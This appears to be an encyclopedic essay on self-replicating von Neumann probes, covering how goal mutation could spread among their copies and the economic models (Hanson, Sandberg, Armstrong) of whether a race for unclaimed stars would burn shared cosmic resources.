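# Self-replicating probes, goal mutation and the burning of shared resources

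## Machines that copy themselves, inherited goals and unowned resources

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. The idea matters to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence because a single launch could in principle fill a galaxy with probes. One worry is that the copies might come to use everything they reach to make more copies and spread faster or farther, until little of these shared resources remains for any other purpose. This outcome is called commons-burning. Whether it could happen depends on how the probes pass on their instructions and on who, if anyone, owns what they find.

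### Von Neumann's design

Animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long ages, more complicated ones. This puzzled von Neumann, because machines seemed able to produce only simpler machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that makes another machine must apparently contain a full description of the product plus rules for assembling it. He answered with an imaginary machine in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts of perhaps a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld and cut.

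The machine has three working units and a tape. Unit A, the constructor, takes a description of any object and builds the object from loose parts. Unit B copies descriptions. Unit C, the control, switches the other two on at the right moments. The tape carries φ(A + B + C), a description of all three units. To reproduce, C first starts B, which turns the description into two identical ones. C then starts A, which uses up one of them to build a new A + B + C. Finally, C attaches the other description to the new machine and releases the pair, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which is the same as what the process began with. If B makes one more description, the parent keeps its own and can reproduce again.

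A reads the description as instructions, while B copies it mark by mark without interpreting it. If the description were only read, the new machine would have no tape and could not reproduce. Including a description of the tape on the tape itself would not solve this, because that description would need to contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann also considered a machine shop that inspects an object, lists its parts and builds a duplicate. He preferred the tape because a linear chain is easy to copy, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction and are hard even to list. The choice determines which changes are inherited. Suppose a grain of dust dents a probe's hull. A probe that reproduced by inspecting its own body would copy the dent into its offspring, but a probe that works from a tape builds the hull described there, without the dent. If a mark on the tape changes,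 however, B copies the changed mark, A builds from it, and all the probe's descendants inherit the change.

Von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, to show what such a change can do. D stands for anything the machine has or makes beyond the equipment for reproduction. A random change in the body of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C lets the machine produce a child, but the child will be sterile. If the change is in the part that covers D, the child carries a modified unit, D′, and reproduces as well as its parent did. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he had likened the description to a gene, in a passage preserved by Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews.

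In a probe, D would include the cameras, the transmitter and whatever makes the probe survey a moon instead of dismantling it. The probe's goal could then change without impairing its ability to reproduce. Goal mutation is a change in what a self-copying machine acts to bring about that is passed on to later copies. Von Neumann's argument shows only that this is possible. His model omits fuel, energy and mechanical force, and gives no rate at which viable changes would arise.

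### How a probe would reproduce, and how fast

*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes the cycle for a real spacecraft. The probe would arrive at a star, mine the asteroids and moons for metals, ceramics, water and carbon compounds, build copies of itself and send them on to other stars. A hop is one generation, from a probe's arrival at one place to its offspring's arrival at the next. Robert Freitas proposed the earliest concept for such a probe in 1980. He scaled up Daedalus, a design for a fusion-powered starship, and gave it a 450-tonne robotic factory as payload, which would land and grow itself to full capacity. The factory's equipment would include excavators, chemical processors, assembly robots and repair units.

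If every machine survives and builds two offspring per round, the population triples each round. One machine becomes 3, then 9, then 27, and after 13 rounds there are 3^13, or about 1.6 million. Ellery gets 424 billion for 24 rounds, but his formula adds up the populations of all the rounds, so it counts surviving machines repeatedly. The population after 24 rounds would be 3^24, or about 282 billion. Both figures exceed the roughly 100 billion stars that Wiley (2011) assumes for the galaxy in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*.

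Travel time is the main limit on how fast probes can fill the galaxy. Ellery supposes that they cruise at a tenth of the speed of light and take about 100 years to travel between neighbouring stars, so each hop covers ten light-years. Twenty-four hops cover 240 light-years, but the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Ellery therefore takes the time to cross the galaxy, about a million years, as the time to fill it. Wiley cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years. All of these are short compared with the age of the galaxy, but crossing it in ten-light-year hops takes some 10,000 successive generations. Ellery argues that probes would hardly evolve over the "small number of generations" they need. That argument holds only if the average hop spans thousands of light-years.

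### Natural selection and the sources of goal mutation

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions in this general form in 1970. They do not require cells or DNA, so a population of machines that met them would evolve too.

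A probe with a slightly different camera passes the difference on, but it leaves no more offspring than its siblings, so selection does not favor it. A greedy variant, a copy that puts more of what it takes into reproduction than the original design does, meets all the conditions for selection. If the original builds two offspring a round, the variant builds three, and parents survive, the original line triples each round while the variant line quadruples. A variant that begins as one machine in a thousand will match the original line in number after about 24 rounds, if both have room to grow.

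Goals could change through copying error, learning or deliberate redesign. In copying error, the case von Neumann described, a mark on the tape flips during duplication. Such changes are random, and most are harmful or have no effect. Engineers have well-developed ways to suppress them, chiefly error-correcting codes, which add redundant marks so that a machine can detect and repair damage.

A probe would learn as it operates, since no builder can foresee every planetary system, and Ellery accepts that adaptability implies a capacity to learn or evolve. Like a dent in the hull, what the probe learns is lost with it unless something writes it into the description from which its offspring are built. Designers would be tempted to allow this, because offspring that start with their parent's experience do better than those that start from nothing. A change in the parent's goals would then be copied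 along with its improved drilling technique.

In deliberate redesign, a probe writes itself a new description, or its makers send one by radio. Redesign can alter many parts at once so that they still fit together, which random error almost never does. Error correction cannot catch it, because a faithful copy of a redesigned description contains no error. Ellery holds that a replicator could run out of control only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and he would withhold those abilities, for instance by keeping the control system in read-only memory. This remedy may well be sound, but a probe that can neither learn nor revise its design must cope with ten thousand unknown systems using what its builders knew at launch.

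### Unowned resources

A commons is a resource that many people use and no single person owns. The standard example, from the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 paper *The Tragedy of the Commons*, is a pasture open to every herdsman. Whoever adds an animal keeps all the gain, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and one more animal brings its owner 1 unit of gain but does 3 units of damage to the pasture. The owner bears 0.3 of the damage and gains 0.7 overall, but the group loses 2. All ten have the same incentive, so they each add animals and the grass fails. Hardin proposed either private ownership or rules that the users agree to enforce on one another. Later research, above all by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, found many villages that had successfully used such rules for centuries.

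The cosmic commons is the matter and energy in space that no one owns and that goes to whoever arrives first. Herdsmen overuse a field they all go on sharing, but settlers race to reach each star system first, and one who burns half a system's fuel on faster ships may win the next system by it. Unlike grass, fusion fuel does not grow back. The villagers Ostrom studied could also watch one another, whereas settlers ten light-years apart wait twenty years for the answer to a complaint, and there is nobody to complain to ahead of the frontier. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, notes that the first mover has the advantage of occupying territory without competition.

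Reproduction need not use up much, however. In the same paper, Ellery argues that a planetary system holds far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so local scarcity would not slow its spread. Rough arithmetic supports him. He puts our asteroid belt at about a thousandth of an Earth mass, which by mass alone would supply some 13 quadrillion payloads of 450 tonnes. A probe that made two copies and stopped would leave the belt almost unchanged. Probes would burn through shared resources only if using more resources brought extra speed or extra offspring, and nothing made the machines stop.

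### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

The worry about runaway probes arose in a dispute over whether extraterrestrials exist. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that, since there are no extraterrestrial visitors on Earth, the galaxy holds no other technological civilization. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, took up the argument in 1980 and brought it to a wider readership the next year with Tipler (1981), *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, a comment in the magazine Physics Today. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) recounts that Tipler added von Neumann's machines to the argument. Leonard Ornstein pointed out in a letter to the magazine that, with these machines, Tipler's argument no longer needed human colonists, who are expensive and fragile. A single civilization would need to launch only one probe. The probe's descendants would carry on even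 if the civilization died, and by now they would have reached every star, including ours. We see none, so Tipler concluded that nobody had ever launched one. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) he still assumed that such an expansion, once begun, never stops.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Centauri Dreams summarizes their argument that the probes are too much like viruses for anyone to build, since they would endanger their makers and every species they met. According to Wiley, a mutation might turn the probes against their home world, or free them from any limit on reproduction, so that they spread like a cancer until they had converted the galaxy's matter into more of themselves. Ellery reports that this would take 150 generations and produce about 10^47 probes. The figure illustrates unchecked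 multiplication in theory but cannot describe machines like Freitas's, because the entire mass of the Milky Way divided among that many probes would come to only a few hundredths of a gram each.

Tipler had conceded the danger in his 1980 paper. According to Wiley, Tipler's answer was that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so deep that any mutated offspring is stillborn. Wiley suggests that a checksum might do this, since a number computed from the description would no longer match if the description changed. He also compares the risk with that of cancer. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and plenty of people never develop a malignant tumour. He infers that the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy is about one hundred-thousandth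 of one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on biology.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it assumes that probes would have the same error rate as cells, whose defences evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. A runaway lineage of probes could also keep spreading through space, whereas a tumour dies with its patient. The larger weakness is that Wiley's estimate covers only copying errors, although he wants probes that are more intelligent than humans and able to examine themselves and recognise abnormal offspring. Such machines would learn, and they could presumably redesign their successors. He proposes asking whether the same disaster could befall a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, and dismissing the fear for probes if it could not. I doubt that many readers would trust that group to avoid the disaster for a million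 years.

Sagan and Newman have the harder case on the original question. As Ellery argues, prudence explains an empty sky only if every civilization was prudent, so one reckless launch is enough to refute the explanation. The objection does not weaken their warning to builders about exactly that kind of launch.

### A race and a drift of goals

A race between settlers could lead them to burn shared resources. Even if each settler has sensible goals and copies its machines perfectly, it may spend nearly all the resources it reaches on the next launch, because a settler that holds back loses the next star to one that doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson built a model of colonization on this logic. Goal drift could have the same result even with a single builder and no rivals, if one probe begins to favour reproduction over its original task and its descendants outnumber the rest.

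Goal drift and a race for resources can each set off the other. A lineage that becomes greedy gives restrained settlers a new competitor, and a race favors any accidental change in copying or learning that makes probes act faster. The two problems need different remedies. Exact copying would prevent the drift but leave the race running. A treaty among settlers might end the race, but it would not restrain a copy whose goals no longer included keeping treaties.

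## Economic theory: why a race for unclaimed stars spends what it reaches

In the 1980s, astronomers' arguments about galactic settlement rested mostly on assumptions about the settlers' character. Sagan and Newman reasoned that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to spread, and those would keep their populations constant. Michael Papagiannis expected the survivors to give up material growth for spiritual goals. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replaced these guesses with an economic model in which the character of the typical settler hardly matters. If some settlers advance faster than others, the fast ones will in time make up the whole edge of the expansion, whatever the rest prefer. Hanson used this effect, frontier selection, to work out how long settlers at the edge would stay at each star, how many probes they would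 launch and what they would leave behind.

### Hanson's model

Hanson calls a probe a seed. A seed lands at an unoccupied star, grows into a colony and later launches seeds of its own, each of which flies past many nearer stars before it lands. Hanson treats unsettled stars as a cosmic commons, where no one enforces property rights. He assumes that colonies differ in what they value, or that their values change over time, and that each acts on its own values because no central authority can stop it. He also assumes that the expansion has run for many generations, long enough for small differences in speed to separate faster settlers from slower ones. In his model, technology no longer improves and nothing travels faster than light.

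Let R be the resources a colony has built up after a stay of length s, and let C be the cost of launching one more seed. The colony can then launch N = R/C seeds. Some will fail in flight, through internal faults or collisions with dust, and more will fail on longer flights. Let A be the number of seeds a colony must launch over a distance x for one to survive on average. The number of new colonies that each colony founds per hop is then

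G = N/A = R/(CA).

A hop takes time T = s + x/v, where s is the stay and x/v is the flight time at speed v. Hanson also allows for the fixed amount of resources a launch site needs and the time a seed needs to stop, but he includes these in R and s.

Suppose that every colony at the frontier founded three new ones per hop. Some of them could launch a little sooner, or aim a little farther, and found only two. Their line would still grow, and it would pull ahead of the others until it formed the frontier by itself. Its descendants could make the same trade again. The process ends only when no line can advance faster without dying out, and at that point G has fallen to 1. Settlers at the frontier therefore behave as if they were solving one problem:

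maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Colonies at the frontier follow this pattern even if none of them wants to. A colony that chooses a different length of stay or a different distance to travel falls behind, and after enough hops it is no longer at the frontier.

### A worked race

Hanson leaves the growth and survival functions open, so the numbers in this example are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a colony's resources, counted in seeds, grow as the seventh power of the time s it stays, so that R = s^7. One unit of time is then how long a new colony takes to gather enough resources for its first seed. Suppose also that a seed survives a flight of distance x with probability exp(−x/L). About 37 percent of seeds then survive a flight of length L, and about 14 percent survive one of 2L.

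At the frontier, one seed survives per colony, so s^7 = exp(x/L), which gives x = 7L ln s. The time spent per unit of distance is s/x + 1/v. The 1/v term doesn't depend on the hop length, so the frontier advances fastest when x/s, and therefore (ln s)/s, is largest. This happens at s = e, or about 2.72. The best hop length is therefore 7L, and each colony launches e^7 seeds, about 1,097, for one survivor.

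| Stay (s) | Seeds launched | Longest hop with one survivor | Distance per unit of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 4.85L | 2.43L |
| 2.72 | 1,097 | 7.00L | 2.58L |
| 3 | 2,187 | 7.69L | 2.56L |
| 4 | 16,384 | 9.70L | 2.43L |

A colony that leaves early can make only a short hop. Waiting lets it travel farther, but past some point the extra distance doesn't make up for the delay.

Suppose that one line of colonies keeps half its resources for other uses, such as a city or a nature reserve. Its best hop is still 7L and it still needs 1,097 seeds, but it must accumulate twice the resources before launching them. Because resources rise as the seventh power of the stay, doubling them multiplies the stay by 2^(1/7), an increase of 10.4 percent. If the original stay was a tenth of the flight time, the whole hop lengthens from 1.1 flight times to 1.1104, and the line falls one hop behind those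 that keep nothing back about every 106 hops.

Saving resources slows a line of probes only slightly here, because resources grow so steeply during a stay. A line that kept nine-tenths of its resources would lose only one hop in about 28. If resources grew only in proportion to the length of the stay, a line that kept half would have to stay twice as long and would lose one hop in every 11.

How much this matters depends on the number of hops. With seventh-power growth, the line that keeps half would fall about 94 hops behind over the 10,000 ten-light-year hops needed to cross the galaxy. If each hop covered 1,000 light-years, it would finish less than one hop behind, a gap that a few unlucky landings could hide.

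### Life at the frontier and behind it

The condition G = 1 means that, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches founds a new colony. Colonies grow fast at each star but lose most of their seeds between stars. In the worked race, 1,096 of every 1,097 seeds are lost, and most of what the race consumes is spent on those lost seeds.

Hanson also finds that frontier settlers would pay a great deal for tougher seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it raises a survival chance from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony could then replace a trillion ordinary seeds with a million that are twice as tough, so it would pay up to a million times the ordinary price for each. If the seeds were twice as tough again, a thousand would be enough. In the worked race, 33 seeds of double toughness would replace 1,097 ordinary ones over the same hop.

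With the same constant risk, frontier colonies do not launch until their local growth has begun to slow. While resources still multiply quickly, a colony gains more distance by growing for another year than by leaving a year earlier. Hanson tentatively concludes that if our descendants share the preferences that a race selects for, they will not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows.

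Accidents leave some colonies behind the frontier, where others have taken many of the stars. The chance Q that a surviving seed finds its star unoccupied is 1 at the very front and lower farther back, so a line of colonies there needs G to be well above 1 just to replace itself. These colonies wait longer before launching and deliver more seeds, and each generation tends to land farther behind the front than the one before. A colony has the resources for only a limited number of seeds, so it cannot replace itself once the chance of finding an empty star drops too low. Hanson concludes that a few stars in every settled region would remain untouched.

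Some colonists also stay at a star after its main launch, if only because the mines and launchers stay behind. Hanson assumes that these stragglers keep the preferences of their frontier ancestors. If the launch has slowed growth at home, they want to leave as soon as possible, and they have little interest in building lasting civilizations or in signalling to anyone. This is the least secure of his results. He admits that he has not modelled how preferences might drift far behind the frontier, where most of the settled volume lies.

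### What "burning" means

Hanson predicts that settlers at the frontier of such a race would take only the resources that let a colony grow fast. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting its mass, may take so long that a colony would lose its place by trying. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly standing. Afterwards the region would be quiet, with very few inhabitants and vast quantities of unused starlight, gas and dust. Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow had instead predicted, in 1986, that colonization would exhaust all material resources behind it.

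Hanson proposed this partly to explain what astronomers see. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than one percent of each star's light, which is hard to reconcile with the view that mature civilizations use most of their stars' output. He suggested that a wave of settlement might have passed long ago and missed the solar system. If so, the nearby region should lack the kinds of matter that support the fastest growth, even though ordinary physical processes ought to have produced them, and there might be abandoned mines or fragments of failed seeds. Far away, the frontier should be visible as a moving wall. Nobody has found any of this evidence, and the simpler explanation, that no wave ever came, is also consistent with the observations.

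So "burning" in Hanson's sense is narrower than using up the whole commons. His settlers use up the resources that fuel further expansion, but he doesn't estimate what share of a region's matter and energy that is. His equations would hold whether it was nearly all or less than a millionth. He also allows for slower settlers with other preferences, who might follow and use what the first wave ignored. If the second wave moved at less than 79 percent of the speed of the first, it would have reached less than half the volume, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49.

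Hanson's later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gives a harsher picture, in which settlers spend almost nothing on luxuries and neglect the long-term state of every star they use. Several of its explicit assumptions matter to the dispute about waste. It assumes that using resources for the seed-to-seed cycle destroys them for other quick uses, and that invading a settled star usually uses more resources than it gains. It also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that the full set of assumptions applies well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

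### Settlers who race now and enjoy later

Hanson's stragglers are impatient because they inherit a preference for being ahead. But selection at the frontier acts on settlers' behavior, and different goals can lead to the same behavior. A settler that values racing for its own sake will launch the same seeds at the same time as one that races to own more stars in the end.

Critics of Hanson's conclusion have based a thought experiment on this point. Two neighbouring civilizations begin to expand at the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. If the Eudaimonians stopped to do this at every star, they would fall behind, like the thrifty line in the worked race. But they can spread at nearly full speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use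 what they hold to support those lives.

The Eudaimonians' probes are then slower only because they carry the added weight of an instruction to change course later. A probe must already carry the program that runs it, maps of the sky and a library of engineering. The instruction might add one part in a billion to that data, which is a small part of the probe's mass. If it slows the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years while the Locusts travel ten billion. The difference, a hundredth of a light-year, is trivial compared with the ordinary variation in the distances between stars.

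The expansion of the universe keeps this handicap from becoming fatal. In an endless universe it eventually would be, since the Eudaimonians would trail by a trillion light-years after a trillion trillion. But distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years, and the race has an end. As that end approaches, burning a star to speed up the next launch makes less and less sense because fewer places are left to reach.

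The thought experiment changes two of Hanson's assumptions. It separates what settlers ultimately value from how they behave at the frontier, and it limits the number of generations over which selection can act. It is persuasive about who would own the universe but less reassuring about waste, because the Eudaimonians burn as many resources as the Locusts for as long as the race is close.

It also requires unusual reliability in preserving the instruction to stop. The instruction does not help a colony in the race, so selection will not keep it intact. If it became garbled, every later colony would keep racing, unaware that the original purpose had been lost. Error-correcting codes would prevent most such accidents. Once they slow down, the Eudaimonians must also be able to defend their stars against neighbours who are still racing.

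### Going straight to the last galaxy

Selection among settlers acts over many hops, and in the worked race a line that kept half its resources took about a hundred hops to fall one hop behind. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drop the assumption that settlers would make so many hops. They propose that a civilization take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, which they calculate would take about 31 years, and use the power to fire probes from fixed launchers straight at every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a rocket only for braking. On arrival it would build its own collectors and launch probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Nearly every reachable star would then be two or three hops from home.

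Their preferred payload, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams. They defend this by analogy with a one-gram acorn, which can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's 1980 design. The launch times in the table assume that all the collectors' power goes into the launch.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
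|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Even 11,400 years of sunlight is only about a millionth of what the Sun will give out in its ten-billion-year life. Armstrong and Sandberg answer Hanson on this basis. They argue that with so few generations, settlers have little opportunity to evolve towards rapid and wasteful expansion, so they would not tend to waste resources.

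Fewer hops leave less time for small handicaps to compound and for values to drift, but a race can take place over a single hop, and a rival with a faster probe still takes the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg designed their plan to show that the project is feasible, not to make it as fast as possible, so their energy figures are for a single civilization in no hurry.

Their dust estimates can be used to set L, the distance over which 37 percent of probes survive, in the worked race. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out at 99 percent of light speed for one to reach the most distant target, some 13.3 billion light-years away, and they allow 40. The figure of 31 implies that L is about 3.9 billion light-years. The best hop, 7L, would then be about 27 billion light-years, twice the distance to that target, so even Hanson's frontier settlers would fly the whole way in one hop.

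The figure of 31 is very sensitive to the density of dust, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge, because the number of probes rises exponentially with it. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the most distant galaxies would require about 740 trillion probes each. Sending that many antimatter probes to every galaxy would take the collectors nearly 5 billion years instead of 2.3 hours. This is an upper bound, since most galaxies are nearer. Settlers could avoid the need for most of these probes by stopping on the way. With ten times the dust, the best hop in the worked race shrinks to 2.7 billion light-years, so settlers reach the edge in five hops, still far fewer than the hundred or so needed to eliminate thrift.

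Armstrong and Sandberg count only collisions, whereas Hanson's A also includes internal failure, and nobody knows whether a machine can lie dormant for billions of years and then work. Space is also much dustier inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg suspect that launching directly from the Sun may be impractical and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). Hanson's long chain of short hops is therefore more plausible within galaxies than between them, although Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of probes to be enough even within a galaxy.

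### The price of arriving first

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers how much of their resources two rivals would use on one long flight. His settlers want to go as far and as fast as physics allows, a case the earlier plan left out. He assumes that they can convert matter completely into energy, so everything they own is potential fuel. He also assumes that a claimed star is safe from attack, since its owners could destroy what an invader came for.

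Near the speed of light, the energy of a probe depends on the Lorentz factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc². Suppose that a settler turns a fraction f of its stock of matter into probes and burns the rest to launch them. Setting the energy required equal to the energy available gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

v = c√(1 − f²).

Probes fly at 87 percent of the speed of light if half the stock becomes probes, and at 99.5 percent if only a tenth does. The settler gives up four-fifths of its probes to gain 15 percent in speed, and the share it must give up for each small increase in speed keeps rising. The following figures are for a target 1,000 light-years away.

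| Speed (share of light speed) | Flight time | Kinetic energy per unit of probe mass, in units of c² |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,010.1 years | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 1,001.0 years | 21.4 |
| 99.99% | 1,000.1 years | 69.7 |

The last step more than triples the energy to save about eleven months. Physics alone doesn't settle whether racers would take it, though some readers have taken the large energy use as proof that they must burn almost everything, and others have taken the small time saving as proof that they wouldn't bother. If the first to arrive takes the whole star, winning by a month is as good as winning by ten years, so a small time saving can still be worth a huge amount of energy. But gathering energy takes time. A settler who waits a year to collect the fuel for the last step arrives about a month later than if it had left without it.

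Dust and gas also limit a probe's useful speed. At high speed, a grain of dust hits with explosive force, and thin interstellar gas acts as a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube-shaped probe one metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at γ = 12, about 99.7 percent of the speed of light. A long thin probe could go faster, and a heavier one could carry more shielding, but at some point extra fuel adds no useful speed.

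Reaching the ceiling would take little of the matter available in a race across billions of galaxies. Sandberg considers an unrealistically high limit, γ = 100 million, at which even the faint background radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes an obstacle. Settlers would have to gather matter from a region 464 times as wide as the one they would need for γ = 2, which is 100 million times the volume. He takes one solar system to be enough for γ = 2, so the total is at most 100 million solar systems, about a thousandth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars.

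Under these conditions the richer of two rivals usually wins, because it can match each of the other's launches at a higher speed. A poorer rival might still win by gathering more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80 percent of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its competitor can reach only 55 percent of light speed and would arrive about 120 years later. If the competitor first spreads to nearby stars and pools their resources, it can arrive after 214 years. It must gather for at least 7 years to collect enough, but for no more than 40, or the first group's head start becomes too large.

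This brings back intermediate stops and a little of the selection in Hanson's model. Hanson leaves the resources needed to reach a given speed as an unspecified function, and Sandberg uses physics to specify it. Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, with two exceptions. Settlers might have to send enormous numbers of probes to get one through a dangerous region, or rivals who have all reached the speed limit might keep launching more probes to improve their chances of winning.

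### Spending on numbers instead of speed

The lottery could be the costlier exception, because numbers have no ceiling. Suppose that two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and that each wins a share of it in proportion to what it spends. If one spends a and the other b, measured in galaxies, the first group ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A group that spends a against a rival's b gains from spending more until b/(a + b)² = 1. Because the groups are alike, a = b, and each spends a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns. Each finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a contest, each would have had a whole one. The loss grows with the number of competitors. If n equal groups share the first galaxy, then by the same calculation each burns a fraction (n − 1)/n of its holdings, so ten groups would burn 90 percent.

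This is the most direct argument that a race would use up most of what it reaches, and it requires neither many generations nor any change in values. It depends entirely on the assumption that settlers divide the prize according to how much each spends, as they might if they sent ever more probes or fought over each system on arrival. Under Hanson's rule, by contrast, whoever lands first keeps the star. If a few well-made probes can secure a star and the defenders can hold it, as both Hanson and Sandberg suppose, then the hundredth probe adds almost nothing and rivals have no reason to send it.

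The contest model also assumes that settlers can use their resources as quickly as they like. A star like the Sun takes ten billion years to release its energy. If the race for a galaxy lasts a million years and the settlers have only starlight to burn, they can use at most one ten-thousandth of what their stars will ever emit. They might burn far more if they could convert matter directly into energy, for instance by feeding it to small black holes, and Sandberg's calculations assume they have something equally powerful. So the waste could be negligible or close to total, depending on whether such technology can be built, which no one knows yet.

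Sandberg cites an argument that resources will be vastly more useful in the far future, when the universe is colder and the same energy supports more computation, so burning them early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. Rivals who agreed on that would have a strong reason to make a treaty. Hanson thinks the treaty would have to hold from the moment competitive settlement becomes possible, because once fast settlers are far enough away, no threat or reward from home can reach them in time. Sandberg also warns that agreements become unenforceable with distance, so settlers who leave under bad rules, or under none, could cause major waste that nobody behind them can prevent.

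## Evolutionary theory: how altered goals arise and spread among copies

In Hanson's race, selection acts on settlers who already have different goals. Evolutionary theory also covers the earlier stage, when one copy with an altered goal appears among billions that kept the original, and its descendants either die out or replace the rest. Several of the theory's equations assume that changes arise at random, which is not true of a machine that designs its own offspring.

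### Shares and totals

Let x_i be the share of the population that belongs to type i, and let f_i be that type's fitness, the rate at which it reproduces. The replicator equation gives the change in the type's share over time:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄).

Here f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Types that reproduce faster than average gain share, and the others lose it. If there are only two types, restrained and greedy, and g is the greedy share, the equation becomes

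dg/dt = g(1 − g)(f_greedy − f_restrained).

While both types exist, g(1 − g) is positive, so the greedy share rises whenever greedy probes reproduce faster than restrained ones, whether the total population is growing or shrinking. The standard equation cannot show a population shrinking because, as *Density games* explains, it adjusts the death rate to keep the total constant.

Suppose that greedy probes use up fuel that every probe needs, and let g be the fraction of probes that are greedy. Each restrained probe leaves an average of 1 − 0.3g working offspring before it wears out, and each greedy probe leaves 10 percent more. These numbers are invented, but they show how the greedy share can rise while the total number of probes falls.

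| Greedy share | Offspring per restrained probe | Offspring per greedy probe | Change in total population per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.997 | 1.097 | −0.2% |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.935 | −10.8% |
| 99% | 0.703 | 0.773 | −22.7% |

In the last row, a greedy probe leaves fewer offspring than a restrained probe did in the first row. Greedy probes still become a larger share of the population because the remaining restrained probes leave even fewer offspring.

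### How many generations a takeover needs

If greedy probes leave a fraction s more offspring than restrained ones, the ratio of greedy to restrained probes grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. To go from one copy in a billion to equal numbers therefore takes

t = ln(10^9)/ln(1 + s)

generations. This is about 2,080 generations for a 1 percent advantage and about 217 for a 10 percent advantage. The same formula gives the advantage that a variant needs to draw level within a fixed number of hops.

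| Hops available | Offspring needed, relative to the original design |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.002 times as many |
| 1,000 | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 1.23 times |
| 10 | 7.9 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times |

Crossing the galaxy in ten-light-year hops takes about 10,000 generations. In that time, a rare variant with a reproductive advantage of 0.2% per generation can grow to half the population. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, nearly every star is two or three hops from home, so a variant would need to make a thousand times as many copies as the original at every hop to do the same. Their argument that so few generations leave little room for evolution holds for changes that start rare and spread only by reproduction.

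A mutation that arises early starts with a much larger share of the population than one that arises late. A variant among the first 27 probes starts as one copy in 27, and with a 1 percent advantage it equals the original type in number after about 330 generations. Luck also matters while a variant is rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that, in a population of constant size, a single mutant with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of founding a lasting line. Its chances are better in an expanding population, because most probes leave surviving offspring.

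The replicator equation also assumes that every probe competes with every other. Probes on opposite sides of the galaxy never compete, so a greedy line could dominate its own sector of the frontier long before it made up half of all probes.

### Adding mutation

The replicator equation only redistributes shares among types that already exist. The replicator-mutator equation adds a table of probabilities, Q_ij, each giving the chance that a parent of type j produces an offspring of type i:

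dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ij − x_i f̄.

Suppose each copy of a restrained probe has a one-in-a-million chance of being greedy, and greedy probes again have a 1 percent advantage. New mutants keep joining the descendants of earlier ones, so greedy probes go from none to half the population in about 930 generations.

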